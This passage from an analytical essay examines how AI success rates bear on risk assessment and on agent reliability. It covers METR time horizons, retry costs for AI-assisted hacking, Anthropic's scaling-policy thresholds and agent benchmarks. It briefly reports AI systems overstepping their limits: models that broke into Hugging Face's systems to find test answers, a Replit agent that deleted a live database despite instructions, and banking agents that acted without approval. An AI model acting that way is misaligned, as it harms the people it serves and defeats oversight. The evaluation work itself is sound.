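METR also argues that the required success rate makes little difference to the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to behave similarly. That expectation is reasonable, but these results are weak evidence for a claim about 99%. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and Kwa acknowledges in a note that they are not fully independent and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". Even if the 99% horizon followed a similar trend, that would not show how long it is.

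### What people do with the 50% figure

Time horizons have become part of risk assessment. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR assessed GPT-5 before release to determine whether that model, or ones soon to follow, could pose a catastrophic risk. METR's report on GPT-5 included the model's 50% and 80% time horizons. METR also assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release.

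A 50% horizon helps such an assessor judge roughly how large a project a model could carry out alone. But the model can occasionally complete longer tasks, and can dependably complete only shorter ones. Ord's formula implies that GPT-5 would succeed one time in ten on tasks of about seven and a half hours. METR's curve puts that length at about 34 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite. An assessor who thinks one success in ten is enough to be dangerous would need one of these longer lengths, but the data don't show which is correct.

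A model with a two-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The most common misreading is that an employer can hand over every task shorter than that. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The two hours refer to how long a person would take, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much faster.

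Even an 80% or 99% horizon would not show which jobs a model could take over. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it. On problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

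Recent results show that a model with a long time horizon can still fall far short of what a job requires. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems in METR's November update, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model behind the "working week" headline.

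## Why might occasional success be enough to treat a hazard as present?

People who treat a hazard as present when a model succeeds only occasionally rely on three arguments. The first is that an attacker who can easily retry will eventually succeed. The second is that someone can probably improve a model that already succeeds occasionally. The third is that a few failures do not show that a model can't do something. The argument about retrying is very strong for some kinds of hacking and weak elsewhere. The argument about failures applies to almost any test, but it justifies caution rather than the conclusion that the hazard exists.

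### The price of another attempt

Irregular proposes that testers report the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It gives results for a leading model on two of its hacking challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a wrongly used encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
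| Moving between machines on a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

An attacker who succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average. At a 1.7% success rate and $3.81 per attempt, that is about 59 attempts, costing about $224. About half of attackers would succeed within 41 attempts, for about $156, but an attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of success would have to budget for 175 attempts, or about $670.

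Failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones, because the model stops when it reaches the goal but otherwise continues to its limit. Successful attempts on the network challenge cost $7.15 on average. An attacker who knew this could abandon each attempt early and start again. If every success cost less than $15, for example, stopping each attempt at $15 would cut the expected cost per success from $965 to at most $360.

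Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges with such manageable costs as "practically solved". That is hard to dispute when the attacker is a criminal who can retry freely. Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole practice network in "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. By the same calculation, at the $85 per attempt that AISI gives for older models, each successful takeover would cost about $283 on average.

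These figures are less precise than they look. Irregular does not report how many attempts each rate is based on, but one success in 24 attempts would give 4.16%. If that was the count, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000. Irregular is considering attackers who can afford $100 or $1,000, and many of them could not afford $38,000.

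The cost also changes over time. Irregular points out that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and that a model that only cut the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000 would still change the real risk. The danger can therefore grow while the success rate stays the same. Tests can also overstate the danger, because real networks have defences that tests often leave out, and an unskilled criminal may not be able to reproduce the testers' setup.

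### When an attacker can retry

Irregular describes the conditions that make low success rates most worrying. The attacker has many possible targets and does not mind which one it compromises. A failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, so the attacker can try the same route again. Victims struggle to identify the attacker, or the attacker does not care about being accused. Defenders have to pick out real attacks from many failed ones and ordinary traffic. Retrying can be worthwhile even when an attack meets only some of these conditions.

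A state-backed group that wants to get into one particular live system, by contrast, can make only a few attempts before someone notices. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the route, and it may have legal or political consequences. The group therefore cares about its chance of success within those few attempts. Some other hazards allow no second attempt.

Attackers also need to know when an attempt has worked. Hackers usually do, because a successful attempt gives them access. A novice who asks a model for ten versions of a laboratory protocol may have no way to pick out the correct one without trying them all, and each trial could take weeks of work and scarce materials. Most of the time and money spent on retrying would then go into testing the protocols rather than running the model.

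### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

Anthropic (2023) turned the argument from improvement into a rule in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For early warning of models that could survive on their own by getting money, moving around computer systems and avoiding shutdown, the company planned to test models on simpler tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Its five placeholder tasks included writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines, planting a backdoor in another language model and adding a feature to web software. Each attempt could cost up to about $1,000, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time.

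Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". If the model passed at least half of the tasks, Anthropic would pause training unless it already had the security measures for the next level of danger.

The table shows how the rule would treat models with different long-run success rates, assuming independent attempts and the same rate on all five tasks.

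| Long-run success rate | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model with a success rate of 10%, the case Anthropic described, would fail any one task about a third of the time and would not trigger the warning about a quarter of the time. The warning becomes more likely than not at a success rate of 6.7%. Requiring three passed tasks also makes the rule less sensitive than it sounds. At a success rate of 1%, a model has a one-in-ten chance of passing any given task but less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of triggering the warning. Uneven abilities would change these results, since a model that always succeeded on two tasks and never on the other three could not trigger the warning.

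### Is a rare success easy to improve?

Anthropic gave no data for its expectation, but a plausible mechanism is that developers can train a model to imitate its own successful attempts. This method needs some successes to train on, and a model that succeeds one time in ten produces plenty.

On AISI's range "Zero Energy", GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. This supports the idea that abilities can improve fast, but it also counts against treating one success in ten as the natural warning sign, because the earlier model had not succeeded even occasionally.

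In that case the developer improved the results by building a new model. An attacker has fewer options. A customer of an online service can rewrite prompts, add tools and generate many answers, and a thief who has stolen the model can also train it further. Anthropic had such a thief in mind when it wrote its 2023 policy, which counted any capability that someone could bring out with extra work costing less than 1% of what the model's original training cost.

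Early reports suggested that tests had not shown everything the models could do. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that Claude 3 Opus, the company's largest model at the time, made no meaningful progress on hacking tests without hints. Given detailed hints about the structure of the attack, it often wrote a program that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic thought better prompts and further training might fix some of the failures. Anthropic also acknowledged, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), that standard techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, could have raised some of its test results slightly. It judged that its models were too far below the thresholds for this to matter.

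It is hard to know how far to take this argument. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says there is "no clear distinction" between trying extremely hard to elicit a capability and training the model to have it. With enough training, almost any model could acquire almost any skill. The 1% limit was a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, and Anthropic dropped it in October 2024.

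Anthropic did not apply the argument to every hazard. Its 2023 policy placed a model below the danger level if the model gave information about biological weapons that search engines could not find, but did so "too unreliably to be useful in practice". A model that is right one time in ten about biology might be as easy to improve as one that is right one time in ten about hacking, so ease of improvement may not explain why the two were treated differently. Retrying seems a better explanation, since a novice may be unable to tell the right answer about biology from the nine wrong ones.

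### How Anthropic replaced the rule

Anthropic's policy defined the dangerous level as a 50% success rate on the tasks, but elsewhere described 50% as a threshold set low to leave a margin before the real danger. When the company later called the threshold a warning line, a critic accused it of weakening the policy without formally amending it. An Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology had changed, and the critic withdrew the accusation after deciding that the original text was ambiguous.

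Five tasks were also too few for the purpose, because a model that could pass 60% of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of five randomly chosen ones about a third of the time.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks by itself would now prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, instead of automatically requiring stronger ones. The new text gave no success rate for those tasks. Anthropic said it no longer thought abilities at the original level called for the stronger safeguards. That reason concerns how much harm such a model could do and does not address the argument that a 10% success rate is easy to raise.

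The company also stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that preset tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. Critics complained that outsiders could check a number more easily than a judgement. They had a point, although the ambiguity over the 50% had already shown that a number is little help when people disagree about what it measures. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

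### What a run of failures rules out

After n failures in a row, the usual 95% upper bound on a model's long-run success rate is the value of p at which the chance of such a run, (1 − p)^n, is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. (These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% at the top. A two-sided interval of the kind used for the cyber ranges would reach a little higher, to 31% after ten failures.)

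Ten failures are therefore consistent with a model that succeeds one time in four. They are especially poor evidence that an attacker who also makes ten attempts would fail. At a success rate of 26%, the attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The evidence is just as poor for any other number of attempts, as long as the tester and the attacker make the same number.

To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance of success is below 10%, a tester needs about 28 failed attempts for each attempt the attacker could make. To show that it is below 1%, the tester needs about 300. If the attacker can make ten attempts at $85 each, the tester would need nearly 3,000 attempts to reach the 1% threshold and would spend about $250,000, compared with the attacker's $850. Few developers could do this for every dangerous task, so convincingly ruling out a hazard usually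 requires more evidence than a count of failures.

Zero successes also put a 95% lower bound on the expected cost per success, which is about a third of the testers' total spending if all attempts cost the same. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that testers abandoned after $2. By this calculation, an attacker's expected cost per success is at least $3,300 on the first task, but the lower bound on the second is only 67 cents.

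All of these bounds use only the number of attempts, but testers normally know more, such as how far the model got each time. If a model gets stuck on the second of 32 steps every time, its failures are far more reassuring than those of a model that keeps reaching step 31.

### From failed tests to a campaign

Evaluators can use that extra knowledge to test the stages of a long task separately. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini models. They divided a task into four milestones, prepared the situation at the start of each, and gave each model ten tries from there. Each model failed all forty of its tries.

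Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what forty failed tries at a task's four milestones imply about an attacker who tries many times. If the chance of success at every milestone were 8.8%, a model would fail all forty tries only 2.5% of the time, and it would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 17,000 complete attempts. Forty failures at the whole task would have been much weaker evidence, because at the same level of confidence they would only have ruled out success rates above 8.8% for the whole task.

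Much of this reassurance depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. Suppose that the attacker makes B tries, each at a single milestone, that there are k milestones, and that each try succeeds with a small probability p. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task is roughly:

B × p^k

If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, it is roughly:

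(B × p)^k / k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Both approximations hold only while the result is small, but the exact calculation for 100 tries at 8.8% shows how far apart the two cases can be. An attacker who has to start again after each failure completes the four milestones about 0.5% of the time. One who keeps all progress completes them about 98% of the time.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then used the forty failures to calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If failure erases all progress, the attacker could make at least 169 tries by a simple bound and 185 by a computer-assisted one. If the attacker keeps all progress, the number is ten.

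The gap is much wider for long campaigns. To keep the risk to one in 10,000 over a million tries, again with four milestones, testers would need about 1,200 failed tests if failure erases progress and about 16 million if it does not.

Hacking often resembles the more dangerous case. An attacker who has stolen a password will usually still have it after the next step fails. But testers tend to restart each attempt from a clean state, so the success rate they measure on complete attempts may be much lower than that of an attacker who can pick up where the last attempt ended.

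The paper's guarantees also rest on assumptions that the tests don't check. The most important is that a model is no more likely to succeed at a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. This would be false if an attacker learned from failures, if the model found a way to skip a milestone, or if success at different milestones had a hidden common cause. For instance, if one clever prompt makes every step succeed, an attacker who has that prompt will find four milestones no harder than one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite research by Højmark and colleagues in which estimates built from milestones could fall below a model's actual success rate on the full task. The figure of 169 is therefore safe to use only if there are good reasons to believe the assumptions.

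### Was the success real?

If a few successes are enough to treat a hazard as present, even one false success can seriously distort the conclusion. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from AISI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar problem in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

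The comparison only partly fits tests of hacking. It takes interpretation to decide whether an ape that makes two signs in a row has formed a phrase, whereas testers can check whether a model has taken control of a machine. But the warning about anecdotes still applies, because a striking transcript means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they made.

Luck can explain some successes. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options will be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time, so the one-in-ten rule would be useless for such a test. But a model can't complete a 32-step network attack by guessing. And if some kind of luck does consistently produce one success in fifty attempts, the role of luck makes no difference to an attacker who can retry.

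If a model needs hints, its results support a narrower claim about risk. Claude 3 Opus came close to producing working attacks only after testers described the structure of the attack, which a novice could not have done. Its near-successes were therefore evidence of what an expert might do with the model, but they provided little evidence about novices.

Flaws in the test are the most troublesome of these explanations. CSIS notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were looking for the solutions to the test they were taking. A correct answer obtained that way is not evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, but the break-in itself was strong evidence of a dangerous skill.

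Even rare scoring errors can make an incapable model appear to succeed. If an automatic check wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model with no ability has about a 10% chance of passing a task under the one-in-ten rule. Over the 299 attempts a tester needs to rule out a 1% success rate, the check would very likely pass at least one failed attempt.

Rare successes take little work to investigate because there are few of them. Someone can read each transcript, look for leaked answers and repeat the attack. Checking failures takes far more work, and a developer who wants to release a model has less reason to do it. In 2023, Anthropic planned both kinds of check, with evaluators confirming task results themselves and a person reading the transcripts of failures to see whether the test setup was to blame.

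### What it means to have a capability

A poor darts player might hit the bullseye once in fifty throws. Most people would still say he can't hit it. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin take a similar view of AI. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. On this account, a model that solves Irregular's encryption challenge in 1.7% of attempts lacks the capability to solve it, which seems to make the risk claim false.

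The objection is much weaker once the claim includes the number of attempts. The darts player has a 95% chance of hitting the bullseye at least once in 150 throws, so he can quite reliably win a prize that requires only one hit during the evening. Similarly, the model cannot reliably solve the encryption challenge in one attempt, but a simple program that restarts the model after each failure can reliably solve it within 175 attempts. An attacker would use the program, so the risk claim should be about the model and the program together.

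"Trying" also needs interpretation. A model may fail because its developer trained it to refuse, or because the testers wrote a poor prompt, and it would be odd to count either as a real try. Anthropic's 2023 policy told testers to use a version of the model trained to be as helpful as possible, so that refusals did not hide an ability. If a real try means an attempt under good elicitation, then even on Harding and Sharadin's definition, failures under weak elicitation are not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

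The 2023 policy broadened the word "capability" further to include abilities that a model would gain from a little more training. Under that definition, a model could have a capability it had never displayed. People who define the word differently can look at the same results and disagree about whether the model "has" the capability, even when they agree about everything it would do. They could avoid this disagreement by stating who would use the model, how many attempts that person could make, and how much work that person could put into improving the model.

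The danger added by a rare success also depends on the user. A skilled criminal who can already carry out an attack gains little from a model that manages it once in 59 attempts, unless the model is much cheaper. The same model could make the attack possible for someone who could never have done it alone.

### What a false alarm costs

A developer can reasonably decide to treat a hazard as present while believing that it is probably absent. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, the company must act as though a model has crossed a threshold whenever it cannot show otherwise. But a developer that acts on every faint sign will often be wrong, and the people harmed by its mistakes include defenders. CSIS reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A rule that kept models with hacking skills away from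 everyone would have denied Hugging Face that help.

How cautious to be depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger, and the harm of a false alarm depends partly on the response it triggers. Under the 2023 rule, a warning stopped training until Anthropic had put stronger security in place or established that the test was too cautious and written a new one. Under the 2024 policy, reaching the checkpoint mainly led to more tests. One success in ten is easy to defend as a reason to run more tests, but using it to justify halting training or withholding a model requires a threat model in which the attacker can keep trying, or evidence that the success rate is easy to raise.

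## Why does working unsupervised require dependable success?

An agent that works unsupervised usually gets one attempt at each job, and nobody corrects its mistakes before they reach a customer or spoil the next step. A success rate high enough to worry a security team can therefore be far too low for an employer. The employer also needs much more evidence, because one success proves that a model can do a task, but showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 in a row.

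### One attempt per customer

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench because a customer gets only one attempt. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. The agent succeeds at least once in five tries, but customers with the same claim get opposite answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and create legal liability.

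τ-bench had faults of its own. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues, which found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some had wrong answer keys, so an agent could handle the request correctly every time and still fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks in their own tests.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such jobs, the agent would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

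| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has compared this effect to compound interest. According to Fortune (2025), he said that with a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, the chance of a correct answer becomes "random". By the formula, the chance is much lower, practically zero. Real agents do better because they can repair some of their mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

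Errors also compound when one system feeds another. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study of three medical tools working in a chain. One read mammograms with 90% accuracy, one transcribed doctors' examinations with 85%, and one made diagnoses with 97%. Together they scored 74%, the product of the three figures. Kahn concludes that one patient in four might be misdiagnosed. That may be too pessimistic, because 74% is the chance that all three tools are right, and some transcription errors would not change the diagnosis.

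The number of failures also grows with the amount of work. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day and succeeds on 95% of them fails 50 times a day. If one failure in a hundred is serious, a serious one occurs every two days. At a success rate of 99.9%, the agent would fail once a day, with a serious failure about every three months. A reviewer who doesn't know which tasks failed has to check all 1,000, so the agent is no longer working unsupervised.

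### Failures that nobody notices

Retrying helps only if someone knows that the first attempt failed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Many failed attempts ended normally, after the agent had made changes that the system accepted. A manager who read only the agent's last message could easily have mistaken these attempts for successes.

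*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives examples from two simulated banks. In one task, the agent had to credit a merchant for returned payments and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it subtracted the fees from the credit and then charged them again, which left the merchant $344.20 short in 23 of those attempts. In another task, all 32 attempts paid out the correct total of $40,000, but 15 divided it wrongly among the recipients, an error that a check of the total would have missed.

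*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) describes AI agents for insurance work whose developers get feedback only later, through consequences such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

Even when someone notices a failure at once, a retry may not undo it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted an entire live database despite explicit instructions not to. The estimates of pass@k and pass^k in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assume that testers reset everything after each attempt, but a bank can't reset its accounts after paying the wrong person. Rupawalla checked nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before acting. In 41 of the 255 attempts in which the agent acted, it had no approval or used a different amount from the approved one.

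### Average success and repeated success

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 show how much an average success rate can hide. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Rupawalla ran each of four models eight times on each of 50 tasks. The banking results below are for the 25 tasks in which the agent received all its instructions at the start.

| Benchmark | Model | Average success rate | Attempts per task | Tasks with success on every attempt |
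|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% |
| Banking (Rupawalla) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 8 | 32% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 8 | 24% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 8 | 0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 34% | 8 | 4% |

The gap varies greatly between models. About 71% of Claude Opus 5's successes came from tasks that it completed all 20 times, compared with 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but seldom completed the same task all 20 times. In the banking tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had similar averages, but Opus 5.5 completed six of the 25 tasks every time, while Gemini failed each task at least once. With so few tasks, the exact percentages are unreliable, but an employer who compared only the averages would have missed an important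 difference.

An agent can have a low pass^k because it is inconsistent or because it lacks the ability to do the tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times, so more consistency would improve its results on that group. It never succeeded on another group of 18 tasks, where it needs more ability.

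Many studies cannot detect any of this because, as Bjarnason and colleagues complain, researchers too often report an average success rate from a single run of each task.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues posted the first version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* in February 2026 and later added newer models. They took four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and broke them down into 12 measurements.

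| Aspect | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar results, steps and costs each time | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Success under changed conditions | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and altered data formats |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches results | Asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Few broken rules and limited harm | Had another language model review each run |

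The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each attempted the 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy (the average success rate) rose steadily over the 24 months, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

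*What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by the software company causaLens, reports that in the February results for GAIA, accuracy rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Kahn also reports that reliability improved one-seventh as fast as accuracy, but on the customer-service benchmark. He probably swapped the two benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found the smaller improvement on GAIA.

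How far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy depends partly on how improvement is calculated. On τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability score of 0.81, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 79.5% and 0.89, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by only 8. But the newer model also removed 48% of the failures and 42% of the shortfall from perfect reliability, and by that measure the two improvements look similar.

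The consistency score is a worse guide to readiness because it also rewards consistent failure. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents that both score 0.84 for consistency of outcome, although one has an accuracy of 12.9% and the other 79.2%. Given these scores, the more accurate agent must have solved at least 59% of the tasks on all five runs, while the other can have solved at most 13% on all five. Dependable success has therefore improved far more than the consistency score indicates.

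The February version also contained an error that made agents look too inconsistent. Its formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, even one with four successes in five attempts. The corrected formula scores that task as 0.36. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula, reports 0.55 to 0.87.

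Even by the corrected scores, whether an agent completes a task still depends a good deal on chance. GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 on τ-bench corresponds to passing some runs and failing others on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that some need to perform best.

Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Newer models judge their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. An agent that could do this could hand its doubtful cases to a person, and its owner could trust it with the rest even if its overall success rate were fairly low.

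### How companies limit their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents to study how companies use agents in practice. Of those surveyed, 86 described systems already in use or on trial. Pan and colleagues identify reliability as the top challenge. In the survey, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their first priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, so fewer than 38% may have had reliability in mind.

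These teams use unreliable models by giving them little freedom. In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of making a mistake is below 10% over ten steps, but 63% over 100. The teams also mentioned complex problems and slow responses as reasons for limiting steps.

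Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance rather than letting the agent plan its own work. Only one allows open-ended exploration, and it does so in an isolated environment with automatic checks. Other teams let the agent read live systems but not change them. One such agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers to review before they change anything. About half of the surveyed agents mainly serve the company's employees, and several teams said they start with employees because mistakes do less harm and experts are close at hand. Seventy-four percent of respondents rely on human judgement to evaluate their agents.

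The study is good evidence of what developers thought they could trust in 2025, but weaker evidence of what agents can do now. Its respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the models they used are now more than a year old. The banking results suggest that the developers' caution is still reasonable, at least for financial work. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle such work unsupervised.

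### How many successes are enough?

The calculation that limits a model's success rate after a run of failures also limits its failure rate after a run of successes. At 95% confidence, it gives these requirements:

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

A single failure in the 1% test raises the number of attempts required from 299 to 473. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of succeeding 299 times in a row.

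The benchmarks above make too few attempts at each task to establish much about any one of them. Twenty successes in twenty attempts are consistent with a long-run success rate as low as 86%, eight in eight with 69%, and five in five with 55%. An employer could use such results to choose promising tasks, but would then need to test those tasks again, because some will have scored well by luck.

Showing that a model is ready to work unsupervised therefore takes much more evidence than showing that it can do something dangerous, which one genuine success can prove. Ruling out a danger takes runs of failures as long as the runs of successes needed to show readiness.

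Rabanser and colleagues suggest in their blog post that agents working alone where the stakes are high need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before their remaining failures stop being a concern. Testing for such a rate would take about 3,000 to 300,000 successes in a row, and someone would have to check every result.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real work. A thousand successes with one wording of a request are weak evidence of how the agent handles other wordings. Test results can become outdated when the developer changes the model. One team told Pan and colleagues that it had to keep older models running because newer ones could break its agents. For this reason, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, recommends retesting agents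 at regular intervals.

### People make mistakes too

The main objection to requiring dependable success is that people are unreliable too. Clerks mistype amounts and doctors miss diagnoses, but their employers still let them work alone. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, and its mistakes are no worse, it seems unfair to insist that it succeed 99.9% of the time.

One reply is that employers understand human mistakes better. They know roughly which jobs a new clerk will find hard, and they have checks for common errors, such as a second signature on large payments. An agent's weak points are harder to predict. At a demonstration, Kahn watched Anthropic's Claude Cowork struggle at first with a simple spreadsheet sorting exercise and later build a sophisticated budget model with no apparent trouble. A manager who had seen only the budget model would not have thought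 to check the sorting.

Agents may also repeat each other's mistakes. Two clerks can share a misunderstanding too, but a company that runs a thousand copies of one model should expect many of them to make the same mistake. A second model may be a poor check on the first, even if it comes from another company. Models from four companies charged the bank's customer twice for the same fees.

Another reply is that it is easier to hold a person responsible than an AI system. This is partly addressed by holding the company legally responsible instead. Princeton University's submission cites a 2024 Canadian ruling that made Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. But the airline cannot warn or dismiss a chatbot as it could an employee, and a chatbot has no job or reputation to lose.

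The objection is a good argument against demanding near-perfection in ordinary office work, where few people would meet a 99.9% standard either. But an employer who uses it to defend a particular agent needs to know how often people fail at the same job and how much harm their failures do. Only 39% of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with people or existing software, so most could not have known this.

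## Do both standards follow from one rule, and when does the usual pairing reverse?

Both standards come from comparing the harm done by two possible mistakes. A developer who suspects a hazard can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. An employer can trust an agent that fails or turn down one that would have succeeded. In both cases, being too cautious usually does less harm, so a small chance of danger is enough to justify safeguards, while an agent needs a high success rate to work alone. This pairing does not hold when the balance of harm is different. For example, some crimes need dependable success, and some useful work is worthwhile even if the agent succeeds only one time in ten.

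### The two thresholds

Suppose a developer thinks that a hazard is present with probability q. If it adds safeguards and the hazard is absent, the false alarm costs C_false. If it adds none and the hazard is present, the extra harm is C_miss. The expected cost of adding safeguards is (1 − q) × C_false, and the expected cost of going without them is q × C_miss. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

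q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

For the employer, let p be the agent's success rate, B the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. Leaving the agent to work alone pays on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means:

p > L / (B + L)

If a failure costs 19 times what a success earns, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%.

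| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, or a failure than the gain from a success | Treat the hazard as present above | Let the agent work alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 19 | 5% | 95% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

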